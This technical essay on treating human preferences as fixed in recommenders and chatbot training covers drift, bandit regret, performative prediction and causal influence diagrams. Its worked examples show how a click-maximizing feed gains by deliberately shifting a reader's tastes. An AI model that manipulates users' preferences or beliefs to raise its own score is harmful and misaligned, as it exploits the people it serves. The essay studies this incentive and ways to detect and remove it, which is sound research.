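# Treating preferences as fixed: small estimation error and the incentive to shift preferences

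## What it means to treat preferences as fixed

Many AI systems act on an estimate of what people want. A news feed ranks articles by how likely a reader is to click on them. Developers train a chatbot on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. In both cases the estimate is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person values it. Designers usually make the stationarity assumption, which is that one unchanging reward function describes a person's preferences over the whole period in which the system learns and acts.

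Taken literally, the assumption that preferences are fixed is false. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence from psychology and economics that hunger alters how patient people are, that adolescents care more than adults about novelty and their peers' approval, and that older people turn toward relationships that matter to them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, traces the assumption to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which engineers designed for settings where a given action in a given situation always earns the same reward. Lambert notes that human preferences drift all the time.

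The practical defence of treating preferences as fixed is that they drift slowly. An estimate from March will still be nearly right in April, and designers can refresh it when the error grows. But this defence addresses only the accuracy of the estimate. A system that treats preferences as fixed also incurs no penalty for changing them, and it may score higher if it does.

### Learning a reward function, then optimizing it

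*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides the task of building a system that does what its user intends into two parts. One part is learning what to achieve, by learning a reward function from the user's feedback. The other is learning how to achieve it, by training a policy to score as high as possible on that reward function. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given what has happened so far.

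Chatbot training follows this pattern closely. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score higher.

In a news feed, the feedback is mostly user behaviour. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, Twitter's published ranking formula multiplied the predicted probability of each of several user actions by a weight and added up the products. Posts with higher totals ranked higher. The company, now called X, released newer code in January 2026. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* describes a system in which a single machine-learned model replaces the old hand-written rules and predicts those actions from the user's history. The weighted sum serves as the reward function, although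 users were not asked what it should be.

A further design choice is the horizon: how many future steps count when the system's actions are scored. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

as large as possible, where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the system's action, $R$ is the reward function and $H$ is the horizon. With $H = 1$ a feed cares only about the next click. Chatbot training often has this short form too, as Lambert explains, since one prompt and one answer make up a complete episode, though developers can treat a long conversation as many steps.

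Companies that run commercial feeds have a motive to look beyond immediate engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper about the image-sharing platform Pinterest, warns that optimizing for it alone could hurt long-term value to users. Pinterest's engineers learn late, and from few data points, whether users stay with the platform, so the paper uses what people do shortly after a recommendation as a stand-in.

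### Drift and induced shift

Let $\theta_t$ be a person's preferences at time $t$, and let $R_\theta$ be the reward function corresponding to preferences $\theta$. The notation comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which presents a decision model where the reward function itself can change. In that model, $\theta$ includes beliefs and emotions as well as tastes, because all of these affect how a person evaluates what a system does. The stationarity assumption is that $\theta_t = \theta_0$ for every $t$, so the reward function can be written as $R$, without a subscript.

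Imagine someone who reads a news feed every morning. In the spring she has a child and begins to click on articles about schools. This change is drift, because it would have happened whatever the feed had shown her. Over the same months, the feed shows her a chess video every day because a few early clicks suggested that she might like one, and by summer she looks for chess on her own. She would not have done so without the feed, so this is an induced shift, a change in preferences that the system's own actions caused.

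Telling the two apart requires a baseline, which is the path her preferences would have taken under some reference policy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use a policy of doing nothing. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use a recommender that picks items at random, as an approximation to having no recommender. The choice matters because a stream of random articles also shifts people's preferences. A log of clicks does not contain the baseline. If the reader's clicks in June differ from her clicks in January, the log shows the total change but not how much of it the feed caused.

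Some apparent changes in preferences may come from people learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a film recommender whose user is still finding out which films they like. The user's choices improve with experience, while the underlying reward function stays the same. A designer who looks only at behaviour could easily mistake this for a change in preferences.

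An induced shift is not necessarily harmful. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the wider class of cases in which an algorithm alters the data it will later receive. One of its examples is a device that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If the device works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes do not happen, which changes the device's own data as intended.

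### The argument in steps

Once $\theta$ can move, the stationarity assumption raises two questions. How wrong does the estimate of $\theta$ become? And what does the system gain or lose by changing $\theta$? The defence from slow drift answers the question about error. The argument against it grants that answer and goes on:

1. Drift is small over the period in question.
2. So the estimate of $\theta$ is good.
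3. But the objective that the system optimizes has no term for changes in $\theta$.
4. So changing $\theta$ costs the system nothing in itself.
5. So if a changed $\theta$ yields a higher score, the system has a reason to change it.

"Reason" in step 5 means that there is an influence incentive, which is to say that the system can score higher by changing the person's preferences. It does not imply that the system wishes or plans to change them. Training that rewards high scores will therefore tend to favour policies that change preferences, if such policies arise during training.

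A feed could profit from moving preferences (step 5) even if they hardly drift (step 1). Drift is by definition the change that would happen whatever the system did, so small drift doesn't limit how far preferences would move if something pushed them.

Step 3 is a claim about how designers write objectives, and for feeds it is almost literally true. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call the standard measures of engagement "preference-change-agnostic". A recommender could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well on these measures, as long as the user stayed engaged.

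Step 5 is conditional. The system's actions must be able to move $\theta$, and the new $\theta$ must score enough higher to make up, within the horizon, for whatever the system gave up to get there. Steps 1 to 4 don't guarantee this. Suppose a feed shows ten items a day. The reader clicks on four in ten local news items and two in ten celebrity items, but twenty days of only celebrity items would change her taste, and from then on she would click on six in ten of them. Compared with showing local news, changing her taste loses two clicks a day for twenty days, forty in all, and then gains two a day, so it breaks even on day forty. Over a horizon of thirty days, the feed gets more clicks by showing local news, 120 against 100. Over a hundred days, it gets more by changing her taste, 520 against 400. If she came to click on only three in ten celebrity items, changing her taste would never produce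 more clicks. These totals would be the same even if the feed's estimate of her preferences were exactly right every day.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why some preferences score higher than others. More content may be available for some tastes, or a strong taste for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a mild interest in several. Krueger and colleagues point to predictability. A recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can score higher by improving its predictions or by changing its users so they are easier to predict. Each explanation is a claim about particular content and particular people, and has to be checked for that content and those people.

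The totals also depend on which preferences are used for scoring. The invented feed uses live feedback, meaning clicks, ratings or approval that reflect the reader's preferences when she gives them. Its designers may write $R$, but the score on day $t$ comes from $R_{\theta_t}$, so changing her preferences changes how items are scored. Suppose the designers instead learn her preferences once, on day zero, and use that fixed model for all later scoring. Celebrity items would then always score two out of ten. A hundred days of them would total 200, against 400 for local news, so the gain from changing her taste would disappear. Other gains can remain, because preferences also affect what she does, and her actions can affect the score even when her new opinions do not.

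Both designs treat preferences as fixed, and people who discuss the assumption do not always say which one they mean. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) make a related distinction between methods that adopt a particular set of values or preferences as a static target and a personalized assistant, whose target is whatever preferences it currently infers for its user. The usual ways of training chatbots on human comparisons use static targets, since the feedback dates from the time of data collection and does not update once the model is in use.

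Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised this worry early, in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that social media algorithms built to maximize clicks learn to change users' preferences to make the users more predictable, and that political extremism was one of the results. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this but doubted that existing ones did. It argued that noise and the easier gains from serving people's present tastes would swamp any benefit from changing those tastes.

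### Incentive to change, incentive to preserve, and effect

Even if designers remove the influence incentive, so that the feed can no longer score higher by changing the reader's preferences, her preferences may still change. A feed that optimizes only for the next click will show her chess today because she is likely to click on it today, and she may become a chess enthusiast as a by-product. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) show how to train a system with no instrumental control incentive over a person's preferences (their term, from causal diagrams, for being able to raise the score by influencing them). They warn that the system's policy may still affect those preferences systematically as a side effect, so their method is safe only where such side effects are unlikely to be bad. They offer the hypothesis that political beliefs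 might be robust in this way, since most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions.

A system has an incentive to preserve preferences if it scores higher when $\theta$ stays where it is. This differs from having no incentive to change them. If an article contained a good argument that would change a reader's mind about a tax, a feed that scores higher when her preferences stay the same would have an incentive to withhold it. A feed with no incentive either way would show or omit the article on other grounds. Krueger and colleagues distinguish the two cases and generally prefer that a system have no incentive to change people rather than an incentive to keep them the same, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

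A system can hold preferences in place without an incentive to do so. In simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, each assistant keeps a running record of its user's past values, and its influence draws the user back toward that record. The assistants have no incentive to do this because they do not optimize anything. The pull comes from how the model defines their influence.

A feed might also have an incentive to change its readers' preferences but never change them, because its learning algorithm does not find the sequence of articles that would benefit it or because the readers' preferences do not respond. Measuring whether preferences shifted therefore gives only weak evidence about whether the system had an incentive to shift them.

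## Statistical theory: why a good estimate does not bound the payoff from shifting

The defence from slow drift is strong as a claim about statistics. When preferences change slowly, a system that ignores the change makes only small errors, and a short calculation gives their size. When preferences change faster, several known methods limit the errors. But these results do not determine how much a system could gain by changing preferences itself, because that gain depends on quantities that do not appear in the error calculations.

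### The lag of a pooled estimate

Suppose a feed shows a reader $n$ items of one kind, one per step, and estimates her click probability by the fraction she clicked. This is a pooled estimate, meaning that the oldest click counts as much as the newest. Suppose also that her true click probability rises by $\delta$ at every step and has reached $p$ by the last one. It stood at $p - k\delta$ when $k$ steps remained, so the expected value of the estimate is

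$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(p-k\delta) = p-\frac{n-1}{2}\,\delta .$$

The estimate reflects the reader's preferences half a window ago, so its lag error is about $\delta n/2$, the drift per step times half the window.

The estimate also has sampling error. Even if her taste never changed, the fraction of clicks would typically miss the true probability by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 0.015 with $p$ near 0.6 and a thousand steps. The lag error is smaller than this unless her click probability moves by more than three percentage points over the whole window. So for a slowly changing reader, assuming stationarity adds less error than the sampling error the designers already accept.

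A longer window reduces sampling error but increases lag. With $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the sum $\delta n/2 + \sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is smallest at $n = (\sigma/\delta)^{2/3}$, where it equals $\tfrac{3}{2}\sigma^{2/3}\delta^{1/3}$. This minimum error shrinks towards zero as $\delta$ does. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) gives a general version of this trade-off, in which the error from using the last $r$ samples is at most a sampling term of order $1/\sqrt{r}$ plus the largest change within those samples. The algorithm picks $r$ from the data and comes within a constant factor of the best choice, so designers need not know in advance how fast preferences drift.

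### What the theory of learning under drift proves

An estimate matters because a system uses it to make choices. The standard model of such choices is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of $K$ options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. Regret is how much less total reward the learner gets than some benchmark.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let the mean reward $\mu_t^k$ of each arm $k$ change at any step, gradually or in jumps. They limit only the total change over $T$ steps, by a variation budget $V_T$:

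$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_k\left|\mu_t^k-\mu_{t+1}^k\right|\le V_T .$$

They measured regret against a demanding benchmark, an oracle that picks the best arm at every step. They proved that the smallest regret any method can guarantee is of order $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to a factor logarithmic in $K$.

The window calculation roughly explains the exponents. If the budget is spread evenly, the drift per step is $V_T/T$. The error at the best window is proportional to the cube root of that drift, and adding it up over $T$ steps gives $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With two arms, a budget of 1 and a million steps, the formula gives regret of about 12,600 (ignoring constants), or 0.013 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. For a fixed budget, the loss per step goes to zero as the horizon grows. If the budget grows in proportion to the horizon, regret does too, and no method can prevent it.

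Besbes and colleagues come close to this limit with a simple method that restarts a standard bandit algorithm at regular intervals and discards everything it has learned. In their simulations with a fixed budget, regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, near the predicted $T^{2/3}$. Wei and Srivastava (2021) showed in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that periodic resets, a sliding window and a gradual discount on old data all achieve the best possible order of regret.

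Similar results now exist for language models. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons of answers without a separate reward model. Their version gives older comparisons less weight. With the discount of 0.95 per step used in several of their experiments, a comparison from twenty steps back counts about a third as much as a new one. For a simplified class of models, they proved that the gap to the best current policy shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ in the number of comparisons $n$. This is slow, since halving the gap takes sixteen times as many comparisons. The gap also grows with the square root of the total drift in preferences.

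To test the method, Son and colleagues built datasets in which opinions on global issues moved step by step from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Their method predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, against about 55% for methods that ignore time. In other tests, where preferences switched abruptly shortly before the present, the gap reached 20%. When preferences did not drift, their method was as accurate as the others.

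More recent work makes forgetting selective, since a person who begins to want longer answers probably still cares whether they are accurate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) makes a system less certain only about the features on which its recent predictions were surprisingly wrong. The test used 1,500 people's ratings of answers from 21 language models and reversed some users' preferences partway through. The method scored 4.0 points higher than one that always picks the answer with the highest predicted rating, and did about as well as that method when preferences did not change. A model that received no updates did worse than random choice, scoring 0.480 against 0.537.

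As the last figure shows, the assumption that people's preferences drift slowly can be false. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained models on individual participants' moral choices and tested them on the same people's later answers. For one group of participants, the models got worse over time in three of four settings. But designers can see when predictions get worse, and they can use newer data to correct them.

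### Drift from outside and change from within

In all of these results the change comes from somewhere other than the learner. Besbes and colleagues define regret as

$$\sup_{\mu}\left\{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^*-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{\pi}\right]\right\},$$

where $\mu$ ranges over all sequences of mean rewards within the budget, $\mu_t^*$ is the highest mean reward at step $t$, and $\mu_t^\pi$ is the mean reward of the arm that policy $\pi$ picks. The same sequence $\mu$ appears in both sums. Whatever the learner picks on Monday, Tuesday's rewards are what they would have been anyway.

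Son and colleagues attribute drift to external factors such as changes in the environment and social influence. Their data exist before training begins, so the model being trained cannot affect the data. In the tests by Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, the experimenters reverse the preferences. These theorems and experiments are all about drift, and a small budget in any of them limits only how much outside factors will change a person's preferences.

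Bandit theory names this difference. An arm's reward depends on the time step in a restless bandit, and on how often the learner has pulled that arm in a rested bandit. *Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift* (Amichay and Mansour, 2025) studies rested arms whose mean reward rises linearly with the number of pulls. The paper calls this rise "drift", although the learner causes it. Its motivating example is algorithms that improve as engineers tune them, but a taste that grows with exposure has the same mathematical form.

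Suppose a learner has two identical arms of this kind, each starting near zero and reaching a reward of 1 after $T$ pulls. If rewards were fixed, it would not matter which arm the learner pulled. Here, a learner that always pulls the same arm collects about $T/2$ in total, while one that alternates collects about $T/4$, because neither arm's reward rises above about $1/2$. The alternating learner earns half as much even though it never gives up more than $1/T$ at any step, compared with pulling the arm that currently pays more, and these losses add up to only about $1/2$ over the whole run.

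Amichay and Mansour prove that the best achievable worst-case regret in this setting is of order $K^{3/5}T^{4/5}$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with roughly $\sqrt{T}$ when rewards are fixed. Their algorithm tries each arm for a while, estimates the slope by comparing the average reward in the first and second halves of the trial, projects each arm's total reward to the end of the horizon, and commits to the arm with the highest projection. Doing well in a rested problem therefore involves estimating how rewards respond to the system's own choices, which is the information a feed would need to profit from changing its readers.

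### A worked example

A hypothetical reader clicks on a feed's ordinary items with probability 0.60. The feed can also show a "shift" item, which lowers the click probability by 0.1 at that step but raises it by 0.002 at every later step, up to a ceiling of 0.90. Nothing else changes her taste, so there is no drift.

The designers have a log of 1,000 steps containing ten evenly spread shift items. Over the log, the reader's click probability on ordinary items rises from 0.60 to 0.62. The pooled estimate averages over all the steps, so it lags her current probability by about half the rise, or 0.01. The shift items drew fewer clicks, which lowers the estimate by another 0.001. The sampling error is about 0.015. If an analyst compared the first 500 steps with the last 500, the expected difference would be 0.01 with a standard error of 0.031, so the log would look like that of a reader whose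 tastes were settled.

With data from ten thousand similar readers, the sampling error would fall to 0.00015 and the trend would be easy to see. The estimate would still be off by only about 0.01, and the designers could remove most of that error by using more recent data, so by any ordinary standard they know what this reader likes.

Now suppose a planner chooses items to maximize her clicks over the next 1,000 steps, starting from 0.60. Without shift items it expects 600 clicks. If it shows shift items for the first 150 steps, her click probability reaches the ceiling, and the expected total is

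$$\sum_{k=0}^{149}(0.50+0.002k)+850\times 0.90\approx 97+765=862 .$$

The planner gains 262 clicks, or 44%, by changing a preference that the log shows as almost constant.

The condition for a single shift to pay is simple. With $m$ steps remaining after it, and the ceiling not yet reached, a shift costs 0.1 clicks now and brings $0.002m$ later. It pays when

$$0.002\,m>0.1,\quad\text{that is, when } m>50 .$$

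This inequality does not depend on the rate of change in the log, 0.00002 per step. If the earlier system had shown no shift items, the log would have recorded a constant taste, and the payoff from shifting would be the same.

The logged rate is the effect of one shift item (0.002) multiplied by how often the earlier system showed one (1% of the time). The rate may be low because the reader is hard to influence or because the system rarely showed her shift items. Only the first reason would carry over to a new policy, since the new policy sets how often shift items are shown. The usual measure of drift combines the two numbers, but an analyst who knew which items were shift items, and had enough readers, could estimate them separately.

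The planner in this example has to predict, or learn by trial, that shift items raise later clicks. If its model treated her click probability as fixed, it would count each shift item as a loss of 0.1 clicks and never show one. The stationarity assumption can therefore protect against deliberate shifting when it is built into the planner's model. It does not protect against shifting when designers make the assumption but train the system on live feedback over many steps, because training then rewards any policy that happens to collect the 262 extra clicks.

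A penalty on each shift would also remove the influence incentive if it exceeded the net gain from the first shift item, which is the largest at $0.002\times 999-0.1$, or about 1.9 clicks. The 150th shift gains 1.6 clicks, so a penalty below 1.6 would leave the plan unchanged. A penalty of 1.75 would cut the number of worthwhile shifts to 74. These thresholds rise with the horizon (over 10,000 steps, the first shift would gain nearly 20 clicks), and imposing any penalty requires a way to recognize a shift.

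### A bound over every policy

A defender of the fixed model can repair the argument with a stronger premise. Suppose that preferences stay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $\theta_0$ under every policy the system could adopt, and that the reward for any action changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in $\theta$. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward over $H$ steps when we evaluate each step by the person's preferences at that time, and let $J_0(\pi)$ be the expected total when we evaluate every step by $\theta_0$. The two rewards differ by at most $L\varepsilon$ at each step, so $J$ and $J_0$ differ by at most $L\varepsilon H$ for every policy.

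Let $\pi_0$ be the best policy according to $J_0$, which is the one that designers would choose if they treated preferences as fixed. Let $\pi^*$ be the best according to $J$. Then

$$J(\pi^*)\le J_0(\pi^*)+L\varepsilon H\le J_0(\pi_0)+L\varepsilon H\le J(\pi_0)+2L\varepsilon H .$$

Treating preferences as fixed loses at most $2L\varepsilon$ per step. The same inequality limits the influence incentive, since no policy can beat $\pi_0$ by more than that amount, however cleverly it shifts preferences. (The derivation takes for granted that the designers predict everything else correctly. If changed preferences also alter what situations the system meets, mistakes about those add a further term.)

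This argument supports the stationarity assumption, but only if preferences stay within $\varepsilon$ of their starting point under every policy. In the click example, let $\theta$ be the click probability itself, so that $L=1$. Taking $\varepsilon=0.02$ from the log would imply that treating her preferences as fixed loses at most 40 clicks in a thousand steps, but the true loss is 262. Her taste stayed within 0.02 of its starting point under the policy that produced the log, but over all policies $\varepsilon$ is 0.30. The bound then becomes 600 clicks, which is correct but too loose to be reassuring.

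Suppose instead that her ceiling were 0.62. The best plan would then show ten shift items at the start and gain about 19 clicks over the thousand steps, which is within the bound of 40. For this reader, the fixed model is nearly harmless. But the ten logged shifts take a reader from 0.60 to 0.62 whether her ceiling is 0.62 or 0.90, so the log has the same probability in both cases, and the designers cannot use it to determine which ceiling she has.

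The missing bound could come from evidence about how far people's preferences can be pushed, or from a restriction on the system. For example, a rule that allowed at most ten shift items in a thousand steps would limit the gain to the same 19 clicks, even for the reader with the high ceiling, provided the designers could tell which items were shift items.

Some existing theory makes an assumption of this stronger kind. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that gets comparisons from several sources, such as annotators and reward models, each of which departs somewhat from an ideal judge. They assume that each source's total departure stays below a budget $\omega$ for any sequence of policies the learner might run, including policies it adapts to past feedback. Their ideal judge never changes,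 so this is not a theory of shifting preferences. But if a system could sway its annotators, $\omega$ would have to be large enough to cover the most effective attempt, and past records of annotator agreement would not be enough to set it.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy give a bound with a similar structure for a single choice. If a system picks the option with the highest predicted reward, its reward falls short of the best option's by at most twice its largest prediction error over all the options, including those it has never shown anyone. The factor of two arises because the system may overrate the option it picks and underrate the best one.

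### Regret when the person responds

The alternating learner and the click planner both expose a weakness in the usual definition of regret. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, traced it to the benchmark. (An "adversary" here is whatever generates the losses, and it need not be hostile.) Let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the loss at step $t$ after the actions $x_1$ to $x_t$. Ordinary regret compares the learner's loss with

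$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y_t),$$

where the $X$s are the learner's own actions and $y_t$ is the alternative at step $t$. The alternative inherits the history that the learner created. For a person whose tastes depend on what she has seen, this amounts to asking what another feed would have earned today from the reader as this feed has made her.

Policy regret replaces that sum with $\sum_t f_t(y_1,\dots,y_t)$, the loss from having followed the alternative from the beginning. The two definitions agree if the losses do not depend on past actions. For losses that do, *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) denies that ordinary regret has any natural interpretation.

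In the click example, the two measures rank policies very differently. The benchmark for both is the best sequence of ordinary and shift items over 1,000 steps.

| Policy | Expected clicks | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shift | 600 | 0 | 262 |
| Ten shifts, evenly spread | 609 | 1 | 253 |
| Shift at every step | 777 | 100 | 85 |
| Shift for the first 150 steps | 862 | 15 | 0 |

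A feed that never shifts the reader's preferences has no ordinary regret, because at each step an ordinary item earns 0.1 more clicks than a shift item given her current preferences. The planner that earns 862 clicks has an ordinary regret of 15, the clicks it immediately gives up by showing 150 shift items. Even a feed that shows only shift items earns more clicks than one that never shifts her preferences, although it keeps giving up clicks long after the shift items stop having any effect.

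Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than $T$ against every adaptive adversary. Their proof uses an adversary whose losses depend only on the learner's first action. If that action is a particular $y$, the learner loses 1 at every later step whatever it does, and otherwise it loses nothing. A learner that starts with $y$ with probability $p$ therefore has a policy regret of at least about $pT$. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss at each step after the first.

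They also give a positive result for adversaries with bounded memory, where each loss depends only on the last $m$ actions. The learner repeats each action for a block of steps longer than $m$ and treats the average loss over the block as a single observation. An algorithm with ordinary regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ then has policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$ relative to repeating any one action throughout. In terms of preferences, bounded memory means that the effect of past items wears off after $m$ steps. The invented reader's tastes never revert, so the result does not cover her.

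Low policy regret would not protect the reader's preferences. In the table, the policy with zero policy regret moves her taste as far as it will go, as efficiently as possible. Policy regret counts the clicks a feed missed, including those it could have gained by changing her taste, so a learner with low policy regret in this example has learned to shift preferences. Ordinary regret leaves out those clicks, and a feed that left her taste alone would have zero ordinary regret. Neither measures whether the change was good for her.

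In *Influencing Bandits* (2024), showing an item changes the mix of user types in a population, but the regret at each step compares the chosen policy with the best one for the current mix. Cumulative regret is the sum of these one-step gaps, so a policy incurs no later regret for having made the population less favourable. Agarwal and Brown (2023), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, analyse a recommender that does not know the rule by which past selections change its user's preferences. They find efficient algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$, but only against restricted benchmarks and for certain kinds of preference dynamics. For more ambitious benchmarks, they show that the problem is computationally hard in general. A system may thus have a large incentive to influence preferences but no practical way to exploit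 all of it. This is some reassurance, though hardness in the worst case does not rule out easy gains in ordinary cases.

### Low error on the data, high regret in use

A small average error does not guarantee good choices, even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a reward model is exactly right on 99% of logged items and overrates the remaining 1%, all of one kind, by 0.5. Its average error on the log is 0.005. A policy that maximizes the learned reward may choose only items of that kind, and the average error on its choices is then 0.5. In general, the average error under a new policy can exceed the average error on the log by a factor of up to the largest ratio between how often a case occurs under the policy and how often it occurs in the log.

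Theories of preference learning handle this by assuming sufficient data coverage. The bound by Son and colleagues contains a factor $\kappa$ that compares how widely the trained policy and the data-gathering policy range over the features of answers. A larger $\kappa$ weakens the link between estimation error and regret. Their assumption concerns prompts and answers, but a policy can also move outside the data by changing people's preferences. In the click example, the planner spends most of its time with a reader whose click probability is 0.90, and the log contains no such reader. The coverage ratio for that reader is infinite, and more data from the old policy would not reduce it.

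Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which small errors in the labels lead to large losses. A learner that pools all labels and treats them as correct has regret of order $\omega\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, up to a maximum of order $K$, where $\omega$ is the budget for the labels' total departure from the ideal judge. With 10,000 episodes and a budget of 50, the labels depart from the ideal judge by at most 0.005 per episode on average, yet the formula gives a regret of 5,000. Their own algorithm, which weights the comparisons, has regret of order $\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$ with $M$ sources, or about 100 if there are four. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and the construction is a worst case, so they do not predict what ordinary chatbot training would lose. They do show that nearly correct labels do not guarantee nearly optimal behaviour.

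The closest statistical theory to the problem of shifted preferences is performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. Its central quantity is performative risk, a model's loss on the data its own deployment produces. A model is performatively stable if retraining on those data gives back the same model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from the ones with the lowest performative risk. A feed that updates its estimate every month until the numbers stop changing has reached a stable point. In the click example, retraining would leave the estimate at 0.60 for a feed that never shifts the reader's preferences and at 0.90 for one that has already shifted them to the ceiling, so both are stable points.

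Accuracy does not separate them either. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can pass a very demanding version of this test on the outcomes it brings about and still have the highest possible performative risk.

Squared error shows how the two can come apart. If the true click probability is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected squared error of the forecast is

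$$(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The first term is estimation error, which is zero when the estimate is perfect. The second is the randomness of the reader's behaviour. It is 0.24 when she clicks with probability 0.60, 0.09 when she clicks with probability 0.90, and highest, at 0.25, when she clicks with probability 0.50. A forecaster that shifted her click probability to 0.50 and predicted 50% would therefore be perfectly calibrated but have the worst score a calibrated forecaster can get. Once the estimate is exact, the score can improve only if the second term falls, hence the worry that recommenders may gain by making people more predictable.

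## Causal diagrams: when a system gains by changing preferences

Whether a recommender can gain by making its readers more predictable depends on how its designers compute its score. If a reader's new preferences don't affect the score, the recommender cannot raise it by changing those preferences, however easy they are to change. Designers can often check this before training by drawing a diagram of what affects what.

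### Decision, chance and utility nodes

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. Decision nodes (squares) are the choices the system makes, utility nodes (usually diamonds) are the numbers whose sum it maximizes, and chance nodes (circles) are everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means one quantity directly affects another. An arrow into a decision node means the quantity it comes from is available to the system when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, so a quantity that changes over time, such as a reader's taste, needs a separate node for each moment.

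*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of an app that recommends how many calories to eat. The recommendation is the decision and the user's fitness is the utility. Physical activity affects both fitness and the step count on a fitness tracker. The app cannot observe the activity, so only the step count has an arrow into the decision. The diagram leaves out all magnitudes, so a full model also needs a probability distribution for each chance and utility node, given the nodes with arrows into it. An optimal policy maximizes expected total utility.

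The app would score higher if it could make its user more active, but no arrow leads from the recommendation to physical activity. The intervention incentive, an early measure from the same paper, still counted such cases because it depended only on whether the system would benefit from setting a variable at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, by this measure, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even with no way to do so. They replaced the measure with one that also requires the decision to affect the variable.

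### The instrumental control incentive

Carey (2024) calls the newer measure an instrumental control incentive in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, a thesis that extends work published with Everitt and others in 2021. The definition compares the expected score under an optimal policy with the expected score if the system made the same choices but one variable, $X$, behaved as if the system had chosen differently.

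Let $D$ be the decision, $\mathbf{pa}_D$ the information available when the system makes it, and $\mathcal{U}$ the total utility. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would take if the decision were $d$, and $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ the total utility when only $X$ is changed to that value. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative $d$ and some possible information $\mathbf{pa}_D$ give

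$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid\mathbf{pa}_D\right]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U}\mid\mathbf{pa}_D\right].$$

For the invented reader whose click probability rises from 0.60 to 0.90, the planner's whole schedule of 1,000 items can be treated as one decision, with $X$ as the course of her taste. The best schedule shows 150 shift items and then 850 ordinary ones, for 862 clicks. The schedule without shift items is $d$, under which her taste would have stayed at 0.60. If the planner showed the best schedule but her taste took that flat course, the total would be $150\times0.50+850\times0.60=585$. The two totals differ by 277 clicks, all from the change in her taste, so there is an instrumental control incentive on her taste. Showing the shift items directly loses 15 clicks, so the planner's net gain is 262.

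Because the definition asks only whether the totals differ, it covers incentives to preserve preferences as well as influence incentives.

Checking the definition directly requires the full model. The graphical criterion requires only the arrows: a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node,

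$$D\to\dots\to X\to\dots\to U .$$

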